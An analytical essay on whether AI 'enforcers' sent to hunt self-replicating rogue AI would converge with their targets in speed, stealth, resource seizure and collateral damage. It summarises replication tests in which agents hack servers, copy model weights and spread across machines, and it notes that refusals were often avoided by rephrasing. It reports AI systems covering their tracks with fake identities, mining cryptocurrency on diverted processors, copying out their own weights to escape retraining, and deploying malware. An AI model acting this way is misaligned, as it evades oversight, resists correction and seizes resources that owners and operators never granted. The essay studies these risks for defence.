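# Do AI enforcers come to resemble the rogue AI they hunt?

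## Rogue AI, AI enforcers and the claim that they converge

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend. AI systems today mostly run on computers whose owners can switch them off, so people can usually stop a rogue AI by ending a process or closing an account. Stopping one would be harder if it copied itself onto machines its operators could not reach and those copies copied themselves in turn. A rogue AI and its copies and modified descendants form a rogue lineage, and ending the lineage would require finding every member.

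People might well deploy other AI systems, called enforcers, to find, contain or remove rogue AI. Analysts at RAND, an American policy research organisation, have discussed the idea under the name hunter/killer AI. Enforcers would have to follow their targets onto whatever machines the targets had occupied and act about as fast as the targets did, possibly for years. This raises the suspicion that a long fight would push enforcers towards the traits of the software they were hunting. Nobody has yet observed such a fight. Most of the evidence comes from biology, wars against insurgents, older kinds of hostile software and small experiments with AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions on a computer as well as producing text.

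Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, objects that the word "rogue" credits software with independence and excuses companies such as OpenAI for activity they never restricted. If the word is defined by control and intention, though, it implies nothing about motives or minds. It can also apply to systems that somebody released on purpose. For example, a self-copying AI that a criminal releases to earn money becomes rogue once it escapes the criminal's control and does things the criminal did not intend.

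### What a lineage would need

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, made the worry more specific in 2024 with its rogue replication threat model. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) summarises the model as treating AI agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) then turned the idea into tests. Its *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland, Pencharz and colleagues, 2025) splits replication into obtaining resources, exfiltrating a model's weights (copying them out without permission), replicating onto computing hardware, and persisting there for long periods.

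Weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how a model behaves. If a developer keeps a model's weights on private servers, the model would have to get them past the developer's security to copy itself. An open-weight model doesn't face this obstacle because its weights are public and anyone can run it on their own machines. In some of the tests by Air and colleagues, agents downloaded the weights from a public repository instead of copying them from machine to machine, though nobody had suggested it. A copy also needs a harness, the program that feeds the model instructions and lets it run commands.

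The copy then needs somewhere to run. The largest open-weight model that Air and colleagues tested runs on two data-centre processors, which rent for $5 to $8 an hour. Two smaller models need only one each, at $1 to $2 an hour. A lineage could rent processors, which takes money and usually an identity, or avoid both requirements by breaking into machines that already have them. Black and colleagues found that the models of early 2025 could start up rented servers and write self-propagating programs but struggled to pass the identity checks that providers run on customers.

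Copying helps an AI evade shutdown, because a defender who disables one copy leaves the others running. Air and colleagues think detection is possible in principle, since a replicating agent moves very large files and makes unusual use of processors. But detection is harder in practice because machine-learning companies routinely do both, and in the tests no two copies had quite the same configuration.

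### Replication tests up to October 2026

Air and colleagues report that AISI's measure of replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. AISI notes in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that the improvement appeared only in controlled, simplified environments. Meanwhile, two leading developers gave replication less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic first made it a trigger for a stricter tier of safeguards, then demoted it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from that tier's thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it from a tracked category to a research category, so it no longer holds up a release.

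*RepliBench* scored each step separately, while Air and colleagues at the safety group Palisade Research tested the steps together. They gave each agent a single prompt telling it to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, install a model and harness there, and start the copy. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests. Claude and GPT agents cannot access their own weights, so they installed the weights of Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model.

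| Model | Release | Successes among runs without a refusal | Successes among all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | open-weight | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
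| Qwen3.6-27B | open-weight | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |

Air and colleagues quote the third column, which is the right one for measuring ability. The last column shows how much guardrails (the training and filters that make a model refuse certain requests) still restricted the models, at least for GPT-5.4 and the larger Qwen. Rephrasing the request avoided many of the refusals.

Copies could also make copies. In a single demonstration run, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, with no human intervention after the first prompt. In the larger series of tests, Qwen3.5-122B's success rate fell from 19% at the first hop to 9% at the second and 6% at the third.

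The targets were easy because each had one simple flaw and none of the monitoring a company would normally have, and the prompt named the machine to attack. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and doubted that anyone could push 100 gigabytes through a company's network after every break-in without drawing attention, according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. Palisade's simulator, in which one agent becomes 13,000 within twelve hours, assumes an unlimited supply of such targets, and Palisade calls the figure an upper limit, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*.

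In October 2026, two Anthropic researchers asked whether a lineage could do without data centres. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) had an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters try to set itself up on nine types of hardware, and it succeeded on eight. They also tested spreading across a network of eight simulated Android devices with an entry point left open. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on each device, rather than copying itself.

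So the only models that could manage the whole sequence were too large for cheap devices. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to close the gap by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Even then, the lineage would replicate slowly. Fifteen Android television boxes working together produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second, and on such hardware a model would need between one and six days to set up its successor.

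Outside tests, nobody had reported a self-sustaining lineage. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) wrote on 9 October that AI agents had broken into and out of systems, as in that summer's breach of the model repository Hugging Face, but that full escape remained hypothetical. This is decent evidence that no such lineage existed, but people took at least days, and sometimes weeks or months, to notice the unauthorised hacks by AI agents that came to light in mid-2026, according to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*. A young lineage could go unnoticed for as long.

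A system must also in some sense try to replicate, not just have the ability. AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts at replication in its evaluations, but other researchers have provoked them. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus was trained on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then copied out its own weights in 35 to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition.

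### The claim and the four traits

Convergence means that an enforcer grows more like its target in a named trait because of the conflict between them. The convergence claim is that this happens when people send enforcers against a rogue lineage and the fight lasts long enough for the sides to change. The trait may be speed, stealth, seizure of resources or tolerance of collateral damage, and the claim can hold for one and fail for another. The claim also needs a starting point for comparison, because an enforcer that was already fast when its operators switched it on did not become fast through convergence.

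Speed is the time between spotting a target and acting against it. Pressure to act faster could lead operators to stop requiring a person to approve every removal, because copies multiply faster than anyone can read the requests. The strength of this pressure depends on how fast the lineage copies itself. Palisade's agents needed 30 to 60 minutes per copy, and if every copy made another each hour, one would become about a thousand in ten hours. A lineage on television boxes that doubled every two days would take nearly three weeks to reach that number, which would give a committee time to review removals.

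If enforcers and their targets both become ten times faster, the ratio between their speeds stays the same, but both are now much faster than human-supervised software and in that respect look more alike than before. Anyone who reports convergence in speed therefore has to specify which comparison they mean.

Stealth means hiding one's presence, identity or actions. Transformer reports that during AISI's tests in 2026, an agent invented several identities to get malicious code into an open-source project, then edited its earlier activity to look harmless when somebody raised the alarm. An enforcer would resemble this agent if it started posing as ordinary software, or hiding from a machine's owner what it had done there. Hiding its actions from the owner would be worse, because an enforcer that can do that can probably hide them from its supervisors too.

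Seizure of resources means taking computing power, money or access without the owner's consent. ROME, an experimental agent from a laboratory associated with the Chinese company Alibaba, used processors intended for its own training to mine cryptocurrency, according to Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment*. An enforcer would be seizing resources if it took over strangers' computers to use for monitoring, but not if its operators rented more servers, however many.

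Collateral damage is harm to people or systems that are not the target, and tolerance of it is how much an enforcer or its operators will accept for each copy removed. In the scenario fiction *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, Ånestrand (2025) imagines governments that cannot eliminate every rogue AI without shutting down most data centres. They judge this too damaging and go after the most harmful copies first. Enforcers would converge with rogue AI in the fourth trait if, after a year of losses, the same governments let them take whole data centres offline, along with bystanders' records.

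### What convergence is not

A likeness between enforcer and target proves little by itself, because it can exist without any conflict, most obviously when the two share a base model. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an Anthropic experiment in which three instances of one Claude model, with competing objectives, deployed self-replicating malware against one another. Copies of one model that use the same tactic may only be showing a disposition they shared from the start. If a government built its enforcers on the same open-weight model as the rogues, they would resemble the rogues before any conflict began.

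Capture differs from convergence because the target, or someone helping it, takes over the enforcer by stealing its credentials, rewriting its instructions or persuading it to switch sides. In Ånestrand's story, outsiders persuade a few instances of an AI that the US government has deployed for cyberwarfare to hand over their weights. A captured enforcer resembles the other side because it now belongs to it. The change would probably be abrupt, and the remedy is better security. A converged enforcer, by contrast, still works for its operators and may be doing exactly what they ask.

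An AI's behaviour can also drift without an opponent's influence. ROME had no enemy to learn from, and its developers attributed its cryptocurrency mining to a side effect of reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a system for success. An enforcer trained in a similar way might start taking other people's processors even if it had never encountered a rogue AI.

In principle, an experimenter could tell these causes apart. To test for drift, they could keep some initially identical enforcers out of the fight. If those enforcers change as much as the others, the cause is drift. If enforcers and targets were just as similar before the fight, the base model explains the resemblance. The experimenter could detect capture by checking whose instructions the enforcer follows. In a real emergency, nobody is likely to hold enforcers back as a control group, so observers would struggle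 to tell drift from convergence while it was happening.

### Three routes

Enforcers undergo selection because they exist in different versions and operators build the next generation from whichever removed the most copies of the rogue AI. If the versions that hid themselves scored better, hiding spreads without anyone having to intend it, and the operators may notice only the score. The same process could act on a rogue lineage, though exact copying of weights leaves little variation to select from. Palisade's replicas varied in configuration, such as file locations and start-up scripts. A lineage whose members retrained themselves would vary much more.

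Learning means the system itself adapts during the conflict. An agent that keeps notes between tasks might record that targets escape whenever it announces itself, and then stop doing so. Its developers would find no change in the weights and might find none in the instructions they wrote.

Redesign means that the operators change the system by removing an approval step, granting access to more machines, or loosening guardrails. Qwen models often refused Palisade's task as "unauthorized access", and an enforcer that has to enter other people's computers could refuse for the same reason, which gives its operators a motive to train the refusals away. They might not need to change the model, since a new harness alone can add a good deal of ability.

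Selection requires a population of enforcers and several rounds of winners and losers, but a worried operator can redesign a single enforcer in an afternoon. Redesign also doesn't require enforcers to copy themselves, which matters because the people who build them would have strong reasons to forbid it.

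## Arguments that a hunter of rogue AI must match its target

RAND's proposal for hunter/killer AI takes up a few pages of a short paper about extreme emergencies, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025). Vermeer assumes that a rogue AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and that it threatens human well-being on a large scale and the survival of the US government. He considers three things the United States could do alone and at short notice: explode nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics, shut down the internet, or release AI tools to fight the rogue.

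Vermeer thinks the AI tools are more likely to work than the other two options, though he calls them highly speculative. He has no experiment or simulation of them to rely on, so he lists the abilities an enforcer would need.

### Digital vermin and hunter/killer AI

Vermeer credits the idea of digital vermin to Edward Geist, a colleague at RAND. The vermin would deprive the rogue AI of computing power by copying themselves onto the machines it had reached and keeping the processors busy with useless calculations. Vermeer compares them to a fork bomb, a program that launches new processes until the computer has no capacity left, and to cryptojacking, the use of strangers' devices to mine cryptocurrency. They would need enough hacking ability to enter new systems and stay there. They would also have to modify themselves to colonise unfamiliar machines and compete with the rogue. Ideally they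 would carry a kill switch so that people could stop them after the crisis.

Vermin would therefore seize resources from the day they were released, so this likeness wouldn't count as convergence. They could still come to resemble the rogue in other ways later, because they evolve.

Vermeer allows that designers might treat the kill switch as optional, because slowing the rogue by any means could matter more than recovering afterwards, and because the rogue might find the switch and use it against the vermin. He doesn't discuss the further problem of self-modification. If some copies lost their switch through a change in their code, neither the rogue nor the operators could turn them off, but either could still turn off the rest. After enough generations, most of the vermin might be copies that nobody could turn off, even if the original vermin all had switches.

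Hunter/killer AI would spread to the machines the rogue AI occupied and remove it. Like digital vermin, it must be able to break into systems and stay there. It must also be able to disrupt, contain or eradicate an opponent that adapts and has a lot of computing power. And it must remain under human control or be effectively aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues what people want.

Vermeer isn't very worried about hacking ability, because a world facing such a rogue AI would already contain an AI that could hack that well. But he suspects that the other two requirements may be "mutually exclusive". The rogue would presumably act with great independence, and a hunter without the same independence might lose to it. Operators could pair the hunter with a guardrail AI, a second system that keeps it within limits, but those limits might make it lose.

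Vermeer starts by describing vermin and hunters as tool AI, meaning narrow models whose agency people have removed or restricted. But the vermin evolve, and the hunters may need as much independence as the rogue AI. A hunter good enough to win might therefore no longer count as a tool by his own definition.

Vermeer also gives a reason why a constrained hunter could still win. The rogue AI would have to scrounge for computing power on scattered devices and fight their defences, while the operators of the hunter could give the hunter whole data centres. He thinks this might make up for the constraints, provided that more computing power makes an AI more capable.

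It would take numerical models to estimate how large an advantage in computing power the operators would need, but they could afford a large one. At the rental prices Air and colleagues gave, a government could run a thousand copies of the largest open-weight model they tested for between $44 million and $70 million a year. A rogue lineage of that size would have to steal or earn the same amount. Computing power in a data centre would help the enforcer search for copies and study their code, but the enforcer would still need the owner's permission or a way to break in to reach a copy on a stranger's laptop.

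### From matching to convergence

Vermeer describes what an enforcer would need when its operators release it. The convergence claim is about what happens to it later, and getting from one to the other takes four premises:

1. The enforcer has to compete with its target on the target's terms.
2. Constraints make the enforcer less effective.
3. Operators loosen the constraints when they are losing.
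4. The constraints stay loose afterwards.

Together, these arguments imply that defeats remove an enforcer's constraints and victories don't restore them, so after enough defeats the enforcer has as few constraints as the rogue AI.

The premise that an enforcer must compete on its target's terms is strong for rogue lineages that live on hacked machines and weak for those that rent servers. To remove a copy from a stranger's hacked computer, the enforcer seems to have to break in as the rogue did, then find the copy and delete it before it spreads. But a lineage also has to find money and processors without anyone noticing, whereas an enforcer can work openly and with help. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists money, staff, communication channels, public credibility and the cooperation of authorities among the things a defensive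 AI might have and an attacker might not. If a copy runs on a rented server, the enforcer can report it and the hosting company can close the account, without any hacking.

The same essay argues that the law is the main constraint holding back defensive AIs. People own these AIs and are liable for what they do, so a defensive AI has to stay within the law. A hostile AI can manipulate people, hire helpers with stolen money, and spread to any server it can hack. Guardrails are a handicap too. In the replication tests by Air and colleagues, refusals eliminated more than half of GPT-5.4's possible successes, assuming it would have done equally well in the runs it refused.

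But some constraints could make an enforcer more effective. According to the essay, an owner's approval would give a defensive AI legal permission to stop a hostile one. Without approval, perhaps only an official police AI could act, and the rules would probably vary between countries. Owners are more likely to approve an enforcer that tells them what it deletes and leaves everything else alone. If that gets it onto ten machines for every one it could have broken into, honesty with owners helps it fight rogue AI. A rule that a person must approve every removal is harder to defend on these grounds, because it mostly slows the enforcer down.

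Vermeer's optional kill switch is some evidence that operators who were losing to a rogue AI would loosen the constraints on their hunter, since he was willing to consider giving up a safeguard with no crisis under way. But his scenario assumes a threat so severe that almost any sacrifice is acceptable. A government fighting a lineage that mines cryptocurrency and steals passwords would have much less reason to release something it couldn't recall.

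Law and public opinion would also constrain defensive AI. The Effective Altruism Forum essay treats the legal limits as fairly firm, because people would react against an AI that broke the law, and more strongly the more powerful it was. Legislators could relax the rules, but looser rules might themselves be dangerous and would be hard to pass if the public didn't understand the threat.

*What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (Byrnes, 2022) discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people can. Byrnes expects well-behaved AGIs to fail against out-of-control ones in many scenarios, partly because people wouldn't trust them enough. This distrust also counts against the idea that enforcers come to resemble their targets, because people might restrict their enforcers tightly and lose. One of the few remedies Byrnes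 thinks might work is to use friendly AGIs that aren't corrigible, meaning that people can't correct them or switch them off. That would give up the most important constraint at the start, before any fight had created pressure to do so.

Operators may also not know whom they are fighting. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times, with participants playing the president's senior national security advisers. The scenario begins with a global cyberattack whose source the government can't work out. Participants learned only in the second turn, about a week later in game time, that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure. Operators can't sensibly loosen the restrictions on an enforcer before they know what it should hunt, but if they suddenly identify the culprit after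 a week of losses, they might loosen many of them at once.

The premise that constraints stay loose has the least support. Apart from the kill switch, Vermeer says little about what would happen to enforcers after the crisis. Whether operators could restore the constraints depends on where the enforcers run. If an enforcer runs in its operators' data centre, they can reinstall last month's version, including the approval step, in an afternoon. If it has copied itself onto millions of machines, they can't restore anything unless the copies accept updates, and an update channel is a weakness for the same reason as a kill switch. The ratchet would therefore be technical for self-spreading enforcers and political for centrally run ones, whose operators could tighten the constraints again but might not want to while another lineage could appear. Historians are better placed to judge how often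 institutions give back emergency powers.

Even if all four premises hold, they show only that the enforcer ends up with fewer constraints. It will behave like its target only where the same behaviour is useful to both. Speed is probably useful to both, and either can act faster without approval. Seizing processors is useful to a rogue lineage that has no lawful supply, but an enforcer with data centres gains much less from it, unless it is a kind of vermin that takes processors to deny them to the rogue. An enforcer might want to hide from the rogue, but it has little to gain by hiding from computer owners who would let it in. The argument most directly supports a shared tolerance of collateral damage, because many constraints on an enforcer exist to protect bystanders.

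### The strategy-stealing assumption

Some alignment researchers have hoped that the good side could match the bad side's methods and remain good. Paul Christiano (2019) made this hope precise in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people of similar size could use an analogous strategy to gain about as much influence, which they could then use for whatever they wanted. The name comes from game theory, where a standard proof shows that the second player in certain games can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could adopt it.

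Christiano took the reasoning from Jessica Taylor. Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people with aligned AIs control the other 99%. The people could form 99 groups, each with as much as the unaligned AI. If every group can compete as well as that AI, each should expect to end up with as much influence as it does, so the people together should keep about 99%. The same reasoning works for other starting shares. But it assumes that one side's loss is always another's gain, so it can fail if somebody can destroy resources or threaten to.

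If the assumption holds for enforcers, they have some strategy that serves their operators' goals as well as a rogue lineage's strategy serves its own. They might use the same methods as the lineage, in which case enforcer and target would act alike but have different goals. That would be a fairly comforting kind of convergence. But the enforcer's strategy could also look different. A lineage might hide on stolen processors to secure computing power, while an enforcer could sign a contract with a data centre.

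Christiano meant the strategy-stealing assumption as a working assumption, and he and his readers found several ways it could fail. People need food, air and medicine, and a rogue AI might not, so it could weaken them with a pandemic and they couldn't do the same to it. A rogue AI that kept its existence secret would have another advantage, because people can't respond to an opponent they haven't noticed. In the comments on his post, Christiano added that people might give their resources to an unaligned AI because doing so seemed sensible at the time.

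In the same discussion, Wei Dai argued more generally that an AI that defers to its user's wishes also defers to the user's mistakes, so it will do worse than an AI that understands the user's goals and plans for them with superhuman skill. People may also be unable to copy a strategy that is too subtle for them to understand. Wei Dai concluded that respecting what users want in the short term is in fundamental tension with staying competitive. Six years later, Vermeer raised much the same worry about control and effectiveness.

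Christiano replied that he meant broad wishes, such as making money and staying in control of it. He also meant what a user would want on reflection, which may differ from what the user asks for. Wei Dai objected that Christiano's earlier examples, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday, were far narrower. He suspected Christiano of using narrow wishes to argue that the AI would be safe and broad ones to argue that it could compete. Christiano answered that those examples described systems used in training, and that the deployed AI would be more capable. Other readers still found the distinction confusing.

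The same ambiguity would affect an enforcer's instructions. Operators who approve each removal express narrow wishes, and their enforcer is slow. If they instead tell it to remove whatever they would agree to remove after careful thought, it can act at once, but its prediction of their judgement replaces their judgement. The operators might not see this as loosening a constraint, since the enforcer is still doing what they want as far as anyone can tell.

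Some strategies are also too destructive for anyone with decent values to copy, and this is the exception most relevant to whether enforcers come to resemble their targets. A lineage could encrypt a hospital's records and threaten to destroy them if anyone deleted copies of the lineage. The enforcer can't make a similar threat, because it has to protect the hospital's patients. Another lineage might care only about spreading and use up everything it captures to spread faster. Anyone who wanted those resources for something else would hold back. Rivals can sometimes agree to stop a wasteful contest because it hurts them both, but this lineage doesn't mind waste, so it has no reason to agree.

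Operators who face such an opponent can avoid harming the machines' owners by using more enforcers. If removing a copy carefully takes nine times as long as wiping the whole machine, they need nine times as many enforcers to remove copies at the same rate. If they can't afford that many, they have to accept some harm to owners or let some copies go. How closely enforcers come to match rogue AI in collateral damage may therefore depend heavily on how much money the operators have.

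### Winning without pursuit

Operators wouldn't need to match a rogue AI if it couldn't get into other machines or find processors to run on. The RAND paper *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* hypothesizes that practical safeguards could protect critical infrastructure even from an AI much smarter than people, according to *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum. These safeguards include air gaps (keeping a computer off every network), Faraday cages (enclosures that block radio signals), bandwidth limits, and cryptography.

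The commentary argues that the list is weak because mere humans have already beaten many of these measures. The Stuxnet worm, for example, crossed an air gap. Faraday cages and cryptography fail if an attacker persuades someone to help, and an attacker may need very little bandwidth.

That last objection is much less serious if the aim is to stop replication. A password is a few bytes, so limiting connection speed hardly protects it. A large model might be 100 gigabytes, which would take more than nine days to send at one megabit per second, while Palisade's agents needed at most an hour per copy. The limit would do less against a small model, though. It would also have to cover downloads from public repositories, and many businesses couldn't work at that speed.

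The commentary is more favorable to making an attacker persuade several people in a row. If each of five guards gives in one time in ten, independently of the others, an attacker gets past all five once in 100,000 attempts. But an argument that works on one guard may work on the next, and if all five respond to the same arguments, the chance goes back up to one in ten. The commentary leaves open whether the chance can be made as small as the RAND paper claims. Still, slowness is useful for defense. Requiring five signatures is a good way to protect a power station's controls, although a hunter that needed five for each removal would be far too slow.

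Governments could also try to cut rogue AI off from what it needs to get started. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends better protection for model weights and algorithmic techniques, as well as secure-by-design systems. Governments could track advanced chips, much as they account for nuclear material. But nobody can protect weights that a developer has already published, and tracking chips would matter less if Zhou and Freeman are right about small models on cheap devices.

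None of these measures has to be perfect if there are enough of them. The essay on offence and defence illustrates this with LogiCore-7, a fictional AI that passes its safety tests and then hides spare copies of itself in other systems under the pretext of improving reliability. Security software and wider monitoring detect the pattern, and people shut it down before it gets much further, without sending a hunter after it. The story is only an illustration, and the later layers work because it was written that way. The essay also concedes that layers don't help if an attacker can win outright in a single area. For instance, an AI that could make a sufficiently deadly pathogen might not need to get past the cyber defences.

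Hardening might also not be done in time. According to the commentary on hardening, repeated security reviews could take years, which is too long if AI improves quickly. Decision-makers would have to take the danger seriously first, and many don't.

Vermeer's other two options, nuclear detonations and an internet shutdown, also avoid pursuit because they target what the rogue AI runs on. He estimates that covering an area the size of the contiguous United States with strong electromagnetic pulses would take roughly 50 to 100 nuclear detonations, and ordinary buildings might still shield the computers inside. Other nuclear powers could mistake the detonations for a first strike. To shut down the internet by disrupting how networks route traffic, the US government would have to take control of nearly all the largest network providers, most of which are probably abroad. Even then, the shutdown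 would only contain the rogue AI, and people would have to organise its removal without the internet.

A plan can avoid using hunters and still have the traits that make them worrying. Nuclear detonations would cause far more collateral damage than Vermeer expects from AI tools, and taking over foreign networks would mean seizing resources on a scale no lineage has come near. Patching machines, protecting weights and limiting bandwidth avoid both problems, but they work best before an escape.

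After an escape, these measures would at least slow the lineage down, giving operators more time to review removals and less reason to drop the reviews. Some copies would still be on machines whose owners can't be found or don't care, such as old television boxes that nobody has updated in years. An enforcer can't get permission to enter those machines, so its operators would have to leave the copies there or break in to remove them, as programmers did when they released worms to hunt other worms.

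## What models of coevolution predict

Biologists have spent more than fifty years studying how opponents keep changing in response to each other, a process they call coevolution. Most of their models describe selection, so they apply better to operators who keep the best-performing enforcers than to operators who rewrite an enforcer by hand.

### The Red Queen

In *A New Evolutionary Law* (1973), the biologist Leigh Van Valen used fossils to estimate how long species tend to last. Within any one group, such as the mammals, a species that had existed for a long time seemed about as likely to die out as a newer one, as Solé (2022) recounts in *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen’s “A New Evolutionary Law” (1973)*. If the extinction rate is λ per million years, a set of N₀ species shrinks to N₀e^(−λt) after t million years. At a rate of 0.1, half the species disappear in about seven million years, and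 half of the remainder in the next seven.

This was surprising, because species that keep adapting should become less likely to go extinct. Van Valen proposed that a species' surroundings consist largely of other species, which are adapting too. When a prey animal becomes faster, its predator needs more speed or better sight just to catch as much as before. He called this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who runs hard but stays in the same place.

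Other scientists soon disputed the law of constant extinction, and Solé describes a rival view in which changes in climate and geology matter more than other species over long periods. The idea about opponents has lasted better. *Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) describes it as evolution in a zero-sum game, in which both sides keep changing while their average success relative to each other stays the same.

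If enforcers and rogue AI were in a Red Queen race, operators could improve their enforcers every month and still remove the same share of the copies they found. They might conclude that the improvements were useless, even though the share would have fallen without them. But the Red Queen hypothesis gives no reason to expect the two sides to become alike, and foxes have not come to resemble rabbits despite hunting them for a very long time.

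### Life, dinner and rare enemies

*Arms races between and within species*, by Richard Dawkins and John Krebs (1979), gave biology its standard definition of an arms race. An adaptation in one lineage changes the selection pressure on another, which then evolves a counter-adaptation. If this continues in both directions, it can lead to runaway escalation.

They also asked what might put one side ahead. One answer was the life–dinner principle, taken from Aesop's fable about a fox chasing a rabbit. A rabbit that loses the chase dies, but a fox that loses only misses a meal and may still have cubs before it starves. Being slow therefore reduces a rabbit's chances of reproducing more than a fox's, so selection for speed should be stronger on rabbits, and rabbits should stay ahead. More generally, selection is stronger on the side with more to lose from an encounter.

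The principle seems to fit rogue AI well. A copy that an enforcer catches is gone, while an enforcer that misses a copy can move on to the next one. If this difference were all that mattered, the rogue lineage would change quickly, and the enforcers would change less and fall behind. That would be bad for the operators, but it would also weaken the convergence claim, which requires the enforcers to change.

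The principle went without a formal test for decades, until McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, found that it holds only if all else is equal. Their first model measures success by expected lifespan. Prey die from predators or from other causes, and predators die from hunger or from other causes. In this model, selection is stronger on whichever side owes the larger share of its deaths to the contest between them.

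Suppose there are ten prey for each predator. Each predator attacks once per unit of time and half of its attacks succeed, so predators add 0.05 to each prey animal's death rate. If the death rate from other causes is 1, predators account for just under 5% of prey deaths. If hunger accounts for 10% of predator deaths, selection is about twice as strong on the predators as on the prey, even though a single failed attack does a predator very little harm. With a hundred prey per predator, selection on the predators would be about twenty times as strong.

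Dawkins also named the rare-enemy principle, which holds that a species faces little selection pressure to adapt to an enemy it rarely meets. McLean and colleagues point out that prey usually outnumber their predators, often by a lot, so the rare-enemy principle can easily override the life–dinner principle.

In a fight with a rogue lineage, the relative numbers of copies and enforcers might therefore matter more than what each side stands to lose. If there were a million copies and a thousand enforcers, most copies would never meet an enforcer. Their survival would depend mainly on whether somebody replaced the machine or reinstalled its software, so selection would favour copies that survived reinstallation. The enforcers would meet copies all day, and their operators would scrap the versions that failed. Scrapping is the equivalent of hunger in predators, except that operators decide how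 severe it is. Selection would thus change enforcers most when the lineage was large and the operators were impatient.

In McLean and colleagues' second model, each animal has a running speed, and the faster animal wins each encounter. Speeds vary within each population, with a standard deviation of one unit. When the two average speeds are equal, predators succeed half the time, and a small gain in speed helps most. When the averages are two units apart, the same gain helps only 37% as much, and at four units apart it helps about 2% as much. This is true for the slower side as well as the faster one, because a slow rabbit that gets slightly faster still gets caught.

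In many of the calculations, the two populations eventually got faster at the same pace, with a constant gap between them. Predators tended to be ahead when prey were plentiful, sometimes so far ahead that almost every attack succeeded. The species with shorter generations wasn't always ahead.

The model suggests that an enforcer would face the most pressure to get faster when it was about as fast as the rogue AI. If it were far ahead or far behind, small improvements would hardly matter. But operators, unlike rabbits, aren't limited to small improvements. If removing an approval step made an enforcer a hundred times faster, the operators of one that was far behind could close the whole gap at once.

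### Contests of more and contests of fit

In some contests the side with more of a trait wins, while in others the outcome depends on how well one side's trait matches the other's. *Antagonistic Coevolution Mediated by Phenotypic Differences Between Quantitative Traits* (Nuismer, Ridenhour and Oswald, 2007) models the first kind, because most earlier theory had been about matching. Running speed is a contest of difference, since a fox needs to be faster than the rabbit but it doesn't matter by how much. Cuckoos and the birds whose nests they use are in a contest of matching, in which the cuckoo benefits and the host loses when their eggs look alike.

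When two sides are under pressure to exceed each other in some trait, both move in the same direction. Brockhurst and colleagues call this the escalatory Red Queen. In what they call the chase Red Queen, the pursuer is under pressure to match its victim's trait, and the victim is under pressure to differ from the pursuer. Their traits can cycle without becoming more extreme, especially if the victim has many ways to be different.

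Matching can also make different types of victim become common and then rare in turn, a pattern called the fluctuating Red Queen. Parasites adapt to the most common type of host, so rare types do better and become common, until the parasites adapt to them as well. If enforcers learned to recognise the most common configuration of a rogue copy, unusual configurations would survive and spread in the same way. The enforcers would have to keep learning new configurations, but they wouldn't have to become anything like a rogue AI.

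Opponents grow alike most directly in a same-trait race, in which both sides gain from more of the same trait. A contest of difference isn't always a same-trait race. The camellia weevil drills through the wall of a fruit with its snout, so a thicker wall favours the plant and a longer snout favours the weevil. Both can escalate for a long time without the two species growing more alike. This is a lock-and-key race, in which the sides need different traits. A contest between hiding and detecting is also a lock-and-key race.

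A lock-and-key race can still produce likeness if one side succeeds by imitating the other. Cuckoo eggs come to look like the host's eggs because the resemblance fools the host. An enforcer might similarly pose as a member of the lineage so that real copies would send it their messages. The enforcer would then become more like the rogue AI in its stealth, while the rogue AI would be under pressure to become less like the enforcer. An enforcer that only learns to recognise rogue copies does not come to resemble them in this way.

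Even when both sides of an arms race escalate the same trait, they need not reach the same level. Nuismer and colleagues found no general reason to expect the traits of two interacting species to literally match.

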